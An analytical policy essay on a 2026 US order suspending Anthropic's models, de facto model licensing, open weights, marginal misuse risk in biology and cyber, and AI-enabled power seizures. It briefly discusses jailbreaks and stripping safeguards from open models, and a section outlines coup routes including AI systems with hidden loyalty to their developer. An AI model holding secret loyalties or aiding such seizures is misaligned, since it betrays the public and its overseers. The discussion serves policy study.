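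In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could no longer let foreign nationals use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence. The restriction applied to foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5, the version for general use, had been on sale for three days. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

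Willison had set a script to greet Fable about once a minute. The model answered the 36th greeting just before 7 p.m. Pacific time, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The 37th produced an error message recommending an older model.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. Sacks also said that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

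By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company had seen a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Before the launch, testers from the US government, AISI and elsewhere had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic thought no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

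Outsiders had no good way to judge between these accounts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government hadn't published the order or its reasons, or explained why it singled out Anthropic. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

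The export controls may have been politically motivated. Anthropic had tried to limit how the military could use its models, and the Department of War had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic was fighting in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the controls were probably another way to hurt the company. But the warning reportedly came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and officials had worried about the hacking abilities of Mythos since April. The government may have acted out of both a grudge and a real concern about security.

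The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied partly on its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. It also used a rule meant to keep American technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners.

Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, the new reading is a considerable stretch because a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights. The government's likely reply, according to the essay, is that users could copy the model's abilities by distillation. That is a serious point, but the House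 had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the controls before a court could rule. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5, and he also allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned for users worldwide on July 1. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode lasted less than three weeks, and the public still couldn't tell whether the government's intervention had made the models any safer.

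### Whether this amounted to licensing

On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned to release them to everyone but, at the government's request, gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad release by July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, lists these events and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, since each developer has seen what may happen if it refuses.

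People with quite different politics reached the same view. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary approval system whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* observes that the government took only a few weeks to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

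Strictly, Fable 5 was withdrawn rather than licensed, because Anthropic had released it without needing permission. GPT-5.6 was much closer to licensing, because OpenAI waited for approval, although no law required it to. According to RANE (2026), the company said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default. An official's request has more force when that official has just shut down a competitor's best product, so it would be misleading to call OpenAI's delay a free choice.

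When officials license AI models under secret rules, they can easily favour their allies, and outsiders will find it hard to prove. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration, gives the hypothetical example of officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excluding the Democratic National Committee. Officials could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the competitor. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the administration completed its framework in early August and kept it secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered.

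Several critics of the June order want Congress to pass a better version of the same power into law. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily if it discloses the decision, courts can review it and Congress can override it. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress must set standards and a process.

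A temporary order with quick court review seems the best of these ideas. Officials could still act within hours if a model were helping people attack hospitals, but they would soon have to show a judge their evidence. In June, a review deadline of about a week would have forced the government to either defend its claim about the jailbreak or restore the models much sooner.

### Open weights and seizures of power

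Howard made the best-known argument that such controls are dangerous even when well designed. He co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build AI systems, and was responding to early proposals to license frontier models. Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), reasons roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a pen or a computer, in that nobody can make it incapable of causing harm.
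2. A law that requires the model itself to be safe therefore ends up keeping the public away from it, except through a narrow service such as a chatbot.
3. People with full access to the model then have a great advantage over everyone else.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those people could dominate society, and others will try to join them by training or stealing models of their own.

He warns that this could undo the gains of the Enlightenment, when knowledge and political power spread beyond a small elite. He would regulate harmful uses of AI and support open models, so that society as a whole can study and counter the dangers.

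The second step is too strong. A government could test models and allow publication of those that pass, as Amodei proposes, and most models would remain available. The argument works better for the few models that fail, because a closed developer and the government could keep using them while others could not. Howard's reasoning also depends on AI becoming extremely powerful, which is when publishing the weights would be most dangerous.

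*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how a few people could seize power. Coups have always required help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could make their help unnecessary. The paper describes three ways this could happen, and open weights would affect each differently.

| Route to power | How it works | What open weights would change |
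| --- | --- | --- |
| A loyal AI workforce | Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them | Very little, because leaders choose which systems the state uses |
| Secret loyalties | A developer builds hidden obedience to itself into systems on which others rely | Outsiders could look for it, if the published model is the one in use |
| Exclusive access | A few people alone can use superhuman abilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design | Others would get similar abilities, but months later |

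Open weights therefore help most against exclusive access. A milder form of such access already exists. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, and the executive order lets the government see new models before anyone else outside the company. Both arrangements are far from a coup, but they show how a state can get a lead over the public.

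Computing power limits how much open weights can reduce a government's lead in AI. Suppose that a government has a million accelerators and its opponents have 10,000 in total, and that both use Kimi K3, which needs at least 64 accelerators to run well. The government could run about 15,600 copies and its opponents about 156. Publishing the weights gives both sides the same model but leaves the ratio at 100 to 1. The side with more chips can also train a better model and keep it private.

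The ratio matters more for some tasks than for others. A newspaper searching leaked documents or a court checking whether an order is lawful needs only a few copies of a good model. But watching a whole population or attacking thousands of networks at once takes a great deal of computing, so a large advantage in chips favours whoever wants to do those things. The lag also matters more if AI speeds up AI research, because a three-month lead could then bring a much larger gap in ability.

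Open weights could even help an abusive government, because it needs nobody's permission to use them. Suppose it wanted a model to read 5,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 300 million people. At $0.23 per million tokens, the average price of open models that Nagle and Yue found in 2025, this would cost about $345,000 a day, or $126 million a year, which is a small sum for a large state. The developer of a closed model could refuse the work and cut off the account, but nobody could do so if the state ran downloaded weights on its own machines.

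A private company's refusal is weak protection, however. OpenAI signed a contract to supply the Department of War's classified systems just after the department punished Anthropic for its conditions. According to Chatham House, a national security directive on June 5, 2026 required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some people would also object to a company deciding what an elected government may do.

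Open weights can't prevent a seizure of power by a state or firm that holds most of the chips. At best they make one route harder, by shortening the time that anyone has exclusive access to a capability. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend other protections: developers should give several independent groups access to frontier systems and check those systems for secret loyalties, and governments should buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. Each of these protections would also work for closed models.

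### What foreign customers lost

Foreign customers faced a simpler danger in June, because a government they hadn't elected could take away a tool they used every day. Birchall (2026) writes in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* that European firms had no warning and no right of appeal. Anthropic reportedly has over 300,000 business customers, and its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. Governments lost access too. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the controls took it away within days.

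American customers also lost access to the models, but they were the first to get Mythos back. All the organisations on the June 26 list were American. Foreign companies defending their networks had to wait, even though attackers operate across borders.

A company running downloaded weights on its own machines would not have been disrupted on June 12. It would have kept the model it had tested, its fine-tuning, and the prompts and software built around them. A company renting an open model from an American cloud provider would have been less secure, because the US government could order the provider to stop offering it. But the company could then run the same model on another host.

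The company with downloaded weights would have had this security, but it would have been using a weaker model the whole time. In June 2026 no one could download a model as good as Fable 5, let alone one with the hacking skills of Mythos. Fable's users lost access for less than three weeks and could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime.

Suppose a company gains €120,000 a year by using a closed model instead of the best open one, and a sudden withdrawal would cost it €1 million. The closed model is worth the risk if the chance of withdrawal is below 12% a year. If the company keeps a tested open model as a backup, a withdrawal might cost only €200,000, and the closed model would be worth using if the chance were below 60%, ignoring the cost of the backup. For many companies, the most sensible response to what happened in June is therefore to keep using the closed model and download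 an open one as a backup.

Most companies weren't ready to give up American models. Birchall cites a survey in which 46% of British organisations said political instability was pushing them to keep AI work at home, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had previously taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously. He advises businesses to reduce their most critical dependencies rather than attempt complete independence.

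### Between Washington and Beijing

In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, calls the withdrawal proof that the American "kill switch" is real. It recalls that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 because of an American order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under sanctions. The council argues that putting American companies' servers in France would not help, since the American government could still order the companies to switch off the service.

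China offers these countries an alternative. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and China has presented open models as a way to share the technology with poorer countries. Xi Jinping publicly supported open source in July 2026, in line with this policy. The June controls made China's offer more attractive. RANE, a risk analysis company, warned that American limits on frontier models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Chatham House says that most countries depend on some part of the American technology industry, while others prefer China's open models.

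Accepting the offer makes a country dependent on China for new models. Beijing can't switch off a model that a ministry in Kenya or Brazil has already downloaded, so it has less power over existing users than Washington has over users of Fable. But Chinese companies could stop publishing new models, by choice or on Beijing's orders, and the ministry's model would slowly become outdated.

A Chinese model may also reflect what the Chinese government allows it to say. People who have the model's weights can counter this by retraining it. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A foreign user of a closed model can't do this, whether the developer is Chinese or American. Hidden flaws are harder to correct because users can't see the training data.

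The French council treats reliance on either country as a serious weakness. It wants European governments to favour European suppliers, make it easier for customers to switch, and hire foreign researchers whom American restrictions have unsettled. It also criticises the growing distrust of open weights in Washington and elsewhere, because it thinks this distrust helps a few large companies justify their control.

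Europe so far has only a partial substitute in Mistral, which publishes some of its weights but, as Birchall notes, still trails the leading American laboratories. If access to Mythos were cut off, European defenders could therefore keep using any open-weight models they had downloaded, but they would not have an equally capable tool.

### Public ownership

A government that wants more control than a regulator has could buy shares in AI companies, take one over or build its own models. These options give the state very different amounts of power.

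Shares would give the public part of the profits, but not necessarily any say over the models. They would also give the government a conflict of interest. If it owned part of one laboratory, safety tests that delayed the laboratory's next model would cost the treasury money, and restrictions on competitors would increase its earnings. Using independent testers would reduce this conflict. Holding equal stakes in all the large developers would too, but the government would still have a reason to protect closed developers from open ones.

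A state takeover would put the strongest models, the researchers and much of the computing power under one authority. This would end the conflict between profit and safety that worries supporters of state authority. It would also create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, and leave no independent company to refuse an improper order. A takeover would therefore need stronger checks than regulation does, such as access for courts and the legislature and a record of how officials use the models.

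A state can avoid that danger by building a public model and publishing its weights, because it then doesn't withhold the model from its citizens. The Swiss consortium did this in September 2025 with Apertus, which it trained on a public supercomputer. Its largest version has only 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. The French council wants to reserve part of Europe's public computing capacity, including the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, for frontier research.

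Cost is less of an obstacle if countries share it. If a training run costs $1 billion, the rough figure Goldstein and Salib use, the 27 members of the European Union could fund one a year for an average of $37 million each. They would also need to pay for chips, failed experiments and researchers who could earn far more in California. A public body would also have to make decisions quickly, because models are outdated within months.

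A public developer could aim to stay some months behind the leading models, which would be easier and cheaper than matching them, and make sure that hospitals, schools and government offices always had a good model that no company or foreign government could withdraw. Such a model would have kept a European office working on June 12. It wouldn't have replaced Mythos for the people defending that office's network, so Europe would still have had to bargain with Washington on their behalf.

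## Marginal risk of releasing weights

A public model with downloadable weights would protect a European hospital from an order in Washington. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon could download the same model. How much danger this adds depends on what that person could already do with a search engine, a textbook or another developer's model. Marginal risk is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it:

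marginal risk = *E*(*H* | release) − *E*(*H* | no release)

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the expected harm from misuse over some period if they are released, minus the expected harm if they are not. Expected harm is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. If a model only repeats what textbooks explain equally well, the expected harm is the same either way and the marginal risk is zero. The marginal risk is negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. The expected harm without release is often harder to estimate, because it depends on what attackers, defenders and rival developers would have done otherwise.

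### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate this difference. They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to do six things:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone novice and a state laboratory are different threats.
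2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences. In biology, these include companies that check orders for synthetic DNA.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete, including the one on biological weapons. An open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so could the internet. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models have made things worse.

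The framework sometimes counts against open models. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these with Photoshop, but open image models let people without skill make them on a laptop or phone, and many victims had suffered. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for companies with a stake in openness, such as Meta and Hugging Face, so this finding is some reassurance that they applied the framework fairly.

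Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for harms nobody has thought of. The framework also leaves open what a government should do when the evidence is too thin to decide. Weak evidence favours release if people who want restrictions have to prove the danger first, but favours delay if developers have to prove safety.

The US government put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. In 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

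NTIA's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that hostile countries could build American open models into their military and intelligence systems, but said the marginal risk of this was unknown. It also noted that state-backed hackers had misused OpenAI's closed models. The chapter assumed that the best open models were American and that other countries might copy them. By 2026 most of the strongest open models were Chinese, so an American restriction would now remove far fewer of the models an attacker could download.

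### Choosing the baseline

Two people can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about its marginal risk, because they compare it with different things.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engines and books | Everything the model adds to older tools | It blames the release for help people already get from other models |
| Closed models | What publishing the weights adds | The answer depends on how well closed models' safeguards work |
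| The best earlier open model | What this one release adds | It ignores what all the earlier releases added together |

Publishing an open model adds little risk if a would-be attacker could get the same help from an equally capable closed one. This was often possible in mid-2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to leading closed models, and about 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

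A closed developer can also watch for suspicious users over time. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research, which it had blocked. It couldn't have seen any of them if the scientists had run a downloaded model. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many similar cases it missed, so closed models, the baseline for judging marginal risk, offer partial protection of unknown extent.

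The third baseline is the easiest to use, because anyone can download the earlier model and test it. It also changes quickly. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on June 16. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 41 days later.

Before K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI tested it for hacking but not biology, so the test gave later developers no baseline for biological risk. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the start-up's first open-weight model, Beam, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests on average. A refusal rate can't replace a baseline because it measures how cautious the model is as released, not how much it adds to what people can already do.

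*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm will follow, because people may later fine-tune the model in ways that make it more dangerous.

### Ten small releases

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year of a biological attack that costs $1 trillion. Developers then publish ten open models, one after another, and each makes an attack 15% more likely than before. Together, these small increases raise the annual chance of an attack to about 4%.

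| Release | Annual chance of an attack | Added by this release | Added by all releases so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1st | 1.15% | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
| 5th | 2.01% | 0.26 points | 1.01 points |
| 10th | 4.05% | 0.53 points | 3.05 points |

A rule that allowed any model adding less than 20% to the existing risk would allow all ten models. Yet together they would quadruple the chance of an attack and raise the expected cost from $10 billion to about $40 billion a year. A rule that limited the total chance of an attack to 2% would block the fifth model.

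Defenders of open weights can reasonably reply that if the tenth developer had kept its model closed, attackers would still have had the other nine, so the developer is responsible for at most 0.53 points. If a rival would have published a similar model four months later anyway, the release adds 0.53 points for only a third of a year, or about 0.18 points in all.

Society can also adapt between releases. Governments can require DNA suppliers to check their customers' orders, and researchers can develop vaccines faster. If such measures cut the risk by 13% after each release, they would cancel the increase and keep the chance of an attack at about 1%. But defenders would have to achieve this after each of ten releases, and a model's publisher can't guarantee that they will.

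This reply works better for a developer than for a government. A developer decides whether to release one model, so it makes sense to compare the world with and without that model. A law would apply to all ten, so legislators should compare the world with all ten to the world with none, as long as their law can stop the releases. An American law wouldn't bind developers in China, so if seven of the ten were Chinese and China didn't adopt the same rule, American legislators should count only the risk that the other three add.

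### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI had to estimate the marginal risk of its model gpt-oss before publishing the weights in August 2025. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests. Refusals are weak evidence of an open model's safety, because users can remove the safeguards once they have downloaded it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed.

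Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to build the version of gpt-oss that a capable attacker might build. They produced a copy that almost never refused, then trained it to be as good at biology as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

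They tested this copy on skills needed to make a known pathogen, such as finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. They compared it with three Chinese open models and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

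On OpenAI's own four tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory instructions. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do with open models but would not advance the frontier, and OpenAI released the model.

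The study's researchers gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to its Chinese rivals, which probably exaggerated the difference between them. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. The choice of o3 as the closed baseline was also debatable, because OpenAI had released the newer ChatGPT Agent in July and was already treating it as High in biology.

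Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured its model against a "moving target", under its own rules and without outside oversight. The objection is partly fair. SecureBio helped with some of the tests, but OpenAI chose the baselines and the threshold and made the decision. OpenAI still did more than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing a comparable study.

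Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a series of open models could gradually reach a dangerous level without any clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They also thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

Open models have improved a lot since then, so the gpt-oss result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, a closed model from December 2025. It also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

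CAISI's biology test measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would therefore look dangerous on this test, even though it would be of little use to an attacker. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. The results show that GLM-5.2 is less cautious than American models, but not how much it would help someone who had removed its safeguards.

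### Whether models help novices

Models now do very well on written biology tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes one, the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% in their own specialities. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model in an earlier study outscored 94% of the experts on that test. But making a virus also takes equipment, materials and practical skill, and a model that answers questions well may not much help someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

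Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The participants worked alone, without instructions, on separate tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The companies' safety filters were switched off, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

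Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and the group tended to get further through each task before failing. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

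The low success rates made the trial much less informative than its size suggests. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in work done entirely on computers. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Participants knew which group they were in, which might have affected their effort, but this is unlikely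 to explain a fourfold difference.

One way to reconcile the two studies is to suppose that models supply knowledge but can't supply practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they re-examined participants' chat records and notebooks from Hong's trial, looking at a task that required joining pieces of DNA. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of them failed at the lab work.

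Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the practical step could have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29), rather than 21%. Part of the problem was bad advice from the models, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect.

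Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), they argue from their own laboratory experience, not from an experiment, that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Hong's results give them some support, since five people with no AI and almost no training completed the core tasks. But if some novices can succeed with the internet alone, the baseline risk is higher and less of the total risk comes from AI.

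Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine biology with programming, reports that leading models match or beat human experts. Its developers also had an OpenAI model write and run instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may benefit more from AI because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

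Even a modest effect could matter because an attack could do so much harm. In the ten-release example, the starting risk of 1% a year could come from ten people who try each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise to 1.4% and the expected cost would rise by $4 billion a year. At the low end of Hong's range, the expected cost would instead fall by $2.6 billion a year, and at the high end it would rise by $16.2 billion. These figures assume that help with laboratory tasks carries over fully to a real attack, which is doubtful.

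It would also be wrong to attribute all of that cost to open weights. Hong and colleagues used only closed models, and they compared AI with the internet, not an open model with a closed one. If a closed model with safeguards would have given attackers half as much help as an equally capable open model, the open model would add $2 billion in this example, not $4 billion. A better trial would give one group the internet, another a closed model with its normal safeguards, and a third an open model. The difference between the last two groups would come closest to the marginal risk of publishing weights.

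### Deciding when nobody can undo the release

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, accepts that open weights have large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also concludes that they make misuse harder to prevent and trace, and that they can't be recalled once released. The report notes that several companies strengthened their models' safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

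When people can't rule out a danger, it matters whether they can reverse their decision later. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new open model would do $10 billion of harm over two years, after which similar models would be available anyway. Publishing it brings benefits of $100 million a month, or $2.4 billion over the two years. The expected harm is $500 million, so publishing at once looks worthwhile.

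But if a two-month test caught 80% of dangerous models, it would prevent $400 million of expected harm. The delay would cost $200 million in benefits, and keeping models that failed the test private would cost about $90 million more. Testing first would therefore be better by roughly $110 million, even though publishing at once would also do more good than harm.

The same test might not be worth the delay for a closed model. Its developer could launch immediately, watch how people used it, and withdraw it after two months if it proved dangerous. The expected harm in those two months would be about $42 million, much less than the $200 million cost of waiting. This comparison holds only if the developer notices the danger in time, because withdrawing the model would not eliminate a virus that someone had already made with its help.

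Waiting is justified only if the developer learns something in the meantime. If the test caught only 40% of dangerous models, it would prevent $200 million of expected harm and cost about $240 million, so publishing at once would be better. Waiting would also achieve little if a rival published an equally capable model during those two months. Irreversibility therefore justifies testing open models more carefully than closed ones, but not holding them back indefinitely.

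Past caution has sometimes looked excessive. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full weights in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 turned out to be far too weak to do much harm, but OpenAI couldn't be sure of that in February. Users lost little by waiting nine months, because the model could do very little by today's standards. Hospitals and businesses would lose much more from a similar delay now.

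A dangerous biological model would also stay dangerous for longer than an old hacking model, which becomes less useful as software companies repair the flaws it can exploit. A model that could help someone make a known virus would be just as capable of doing so in ten years, and would run on much cheaper computers by then. The danger would fall only if defences such as vaccines and checks on DNA orders improved, so anyone who publishes such a model is relying on other people to keep improving those defences for as long as copies exist.

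## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders

Attackers and defenders can both download a published model. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter argued that defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to those attackers use, while Amodei, writing for Anthropic, thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

Both claims could be true. A hospital's security team may need a strong model, and publishing that model may still do more for the gang attacking the hospital. The team could also get a strong model by applying for access to a closed one. So the real question is whether defenders are better off when everyone can download a model or when they can use a closed one first. The answer depends on:

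- how quickly each side puts a new model to use
- how long it takes to fix a flaw once someone has found it
- what each side loses when its AI makes a mistake
- who on each side can already use a closed model

### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that attackers can move faster than defenders and suffer less from their mistakes. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out Chismon's reasons. An attacker can easily tell whether an automated attack has worked, because the malicious program runs and contacts its owner. A defender often can't tell whether a change to the network prevented anything. An attacker also loses very little when an attack fails, while a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access as thoroughly as a hacker would.

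Suppose an automated attack costs $10 to try and works one time in ten. The attacker spends $90 on failures for each success. Now suppose a company lets an AI agent make 1,000 security changes a year, and one in 200 stops its systems for a few hours, costing $100,000 each time. These outages cost the company $500,000 a year. To avoid them, it will probably have a person check each change, losing much of the speed of automation. Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts.

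Defenders have legitimate access to their own systems, more computing power and far more people, according to Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, though it adds that none of these advantages helps automatically. Chismon's argument would also hold if every model were closed. Open weights make the imbalance worse mainly because attackers can use them without being monitored.

### How far open models lag in hacking

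In July 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest needed a technical background, and the hardest were meant for people with over ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

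The second kind of test used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few ranges. A model with enough hacking skill can also stall because it loses track of a long plan.

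Open models were also much cheaper at the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One attempt at The Last Ones | Average cost of a short task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column compares Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek, on the tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. With $10,000, an attacker could make about 118 attempts with either Opus model, or 8,400 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek got less far in each attempt, so it would probably suit someone attacking thousands of poorly protected companies better than someone trying to break into a bank.

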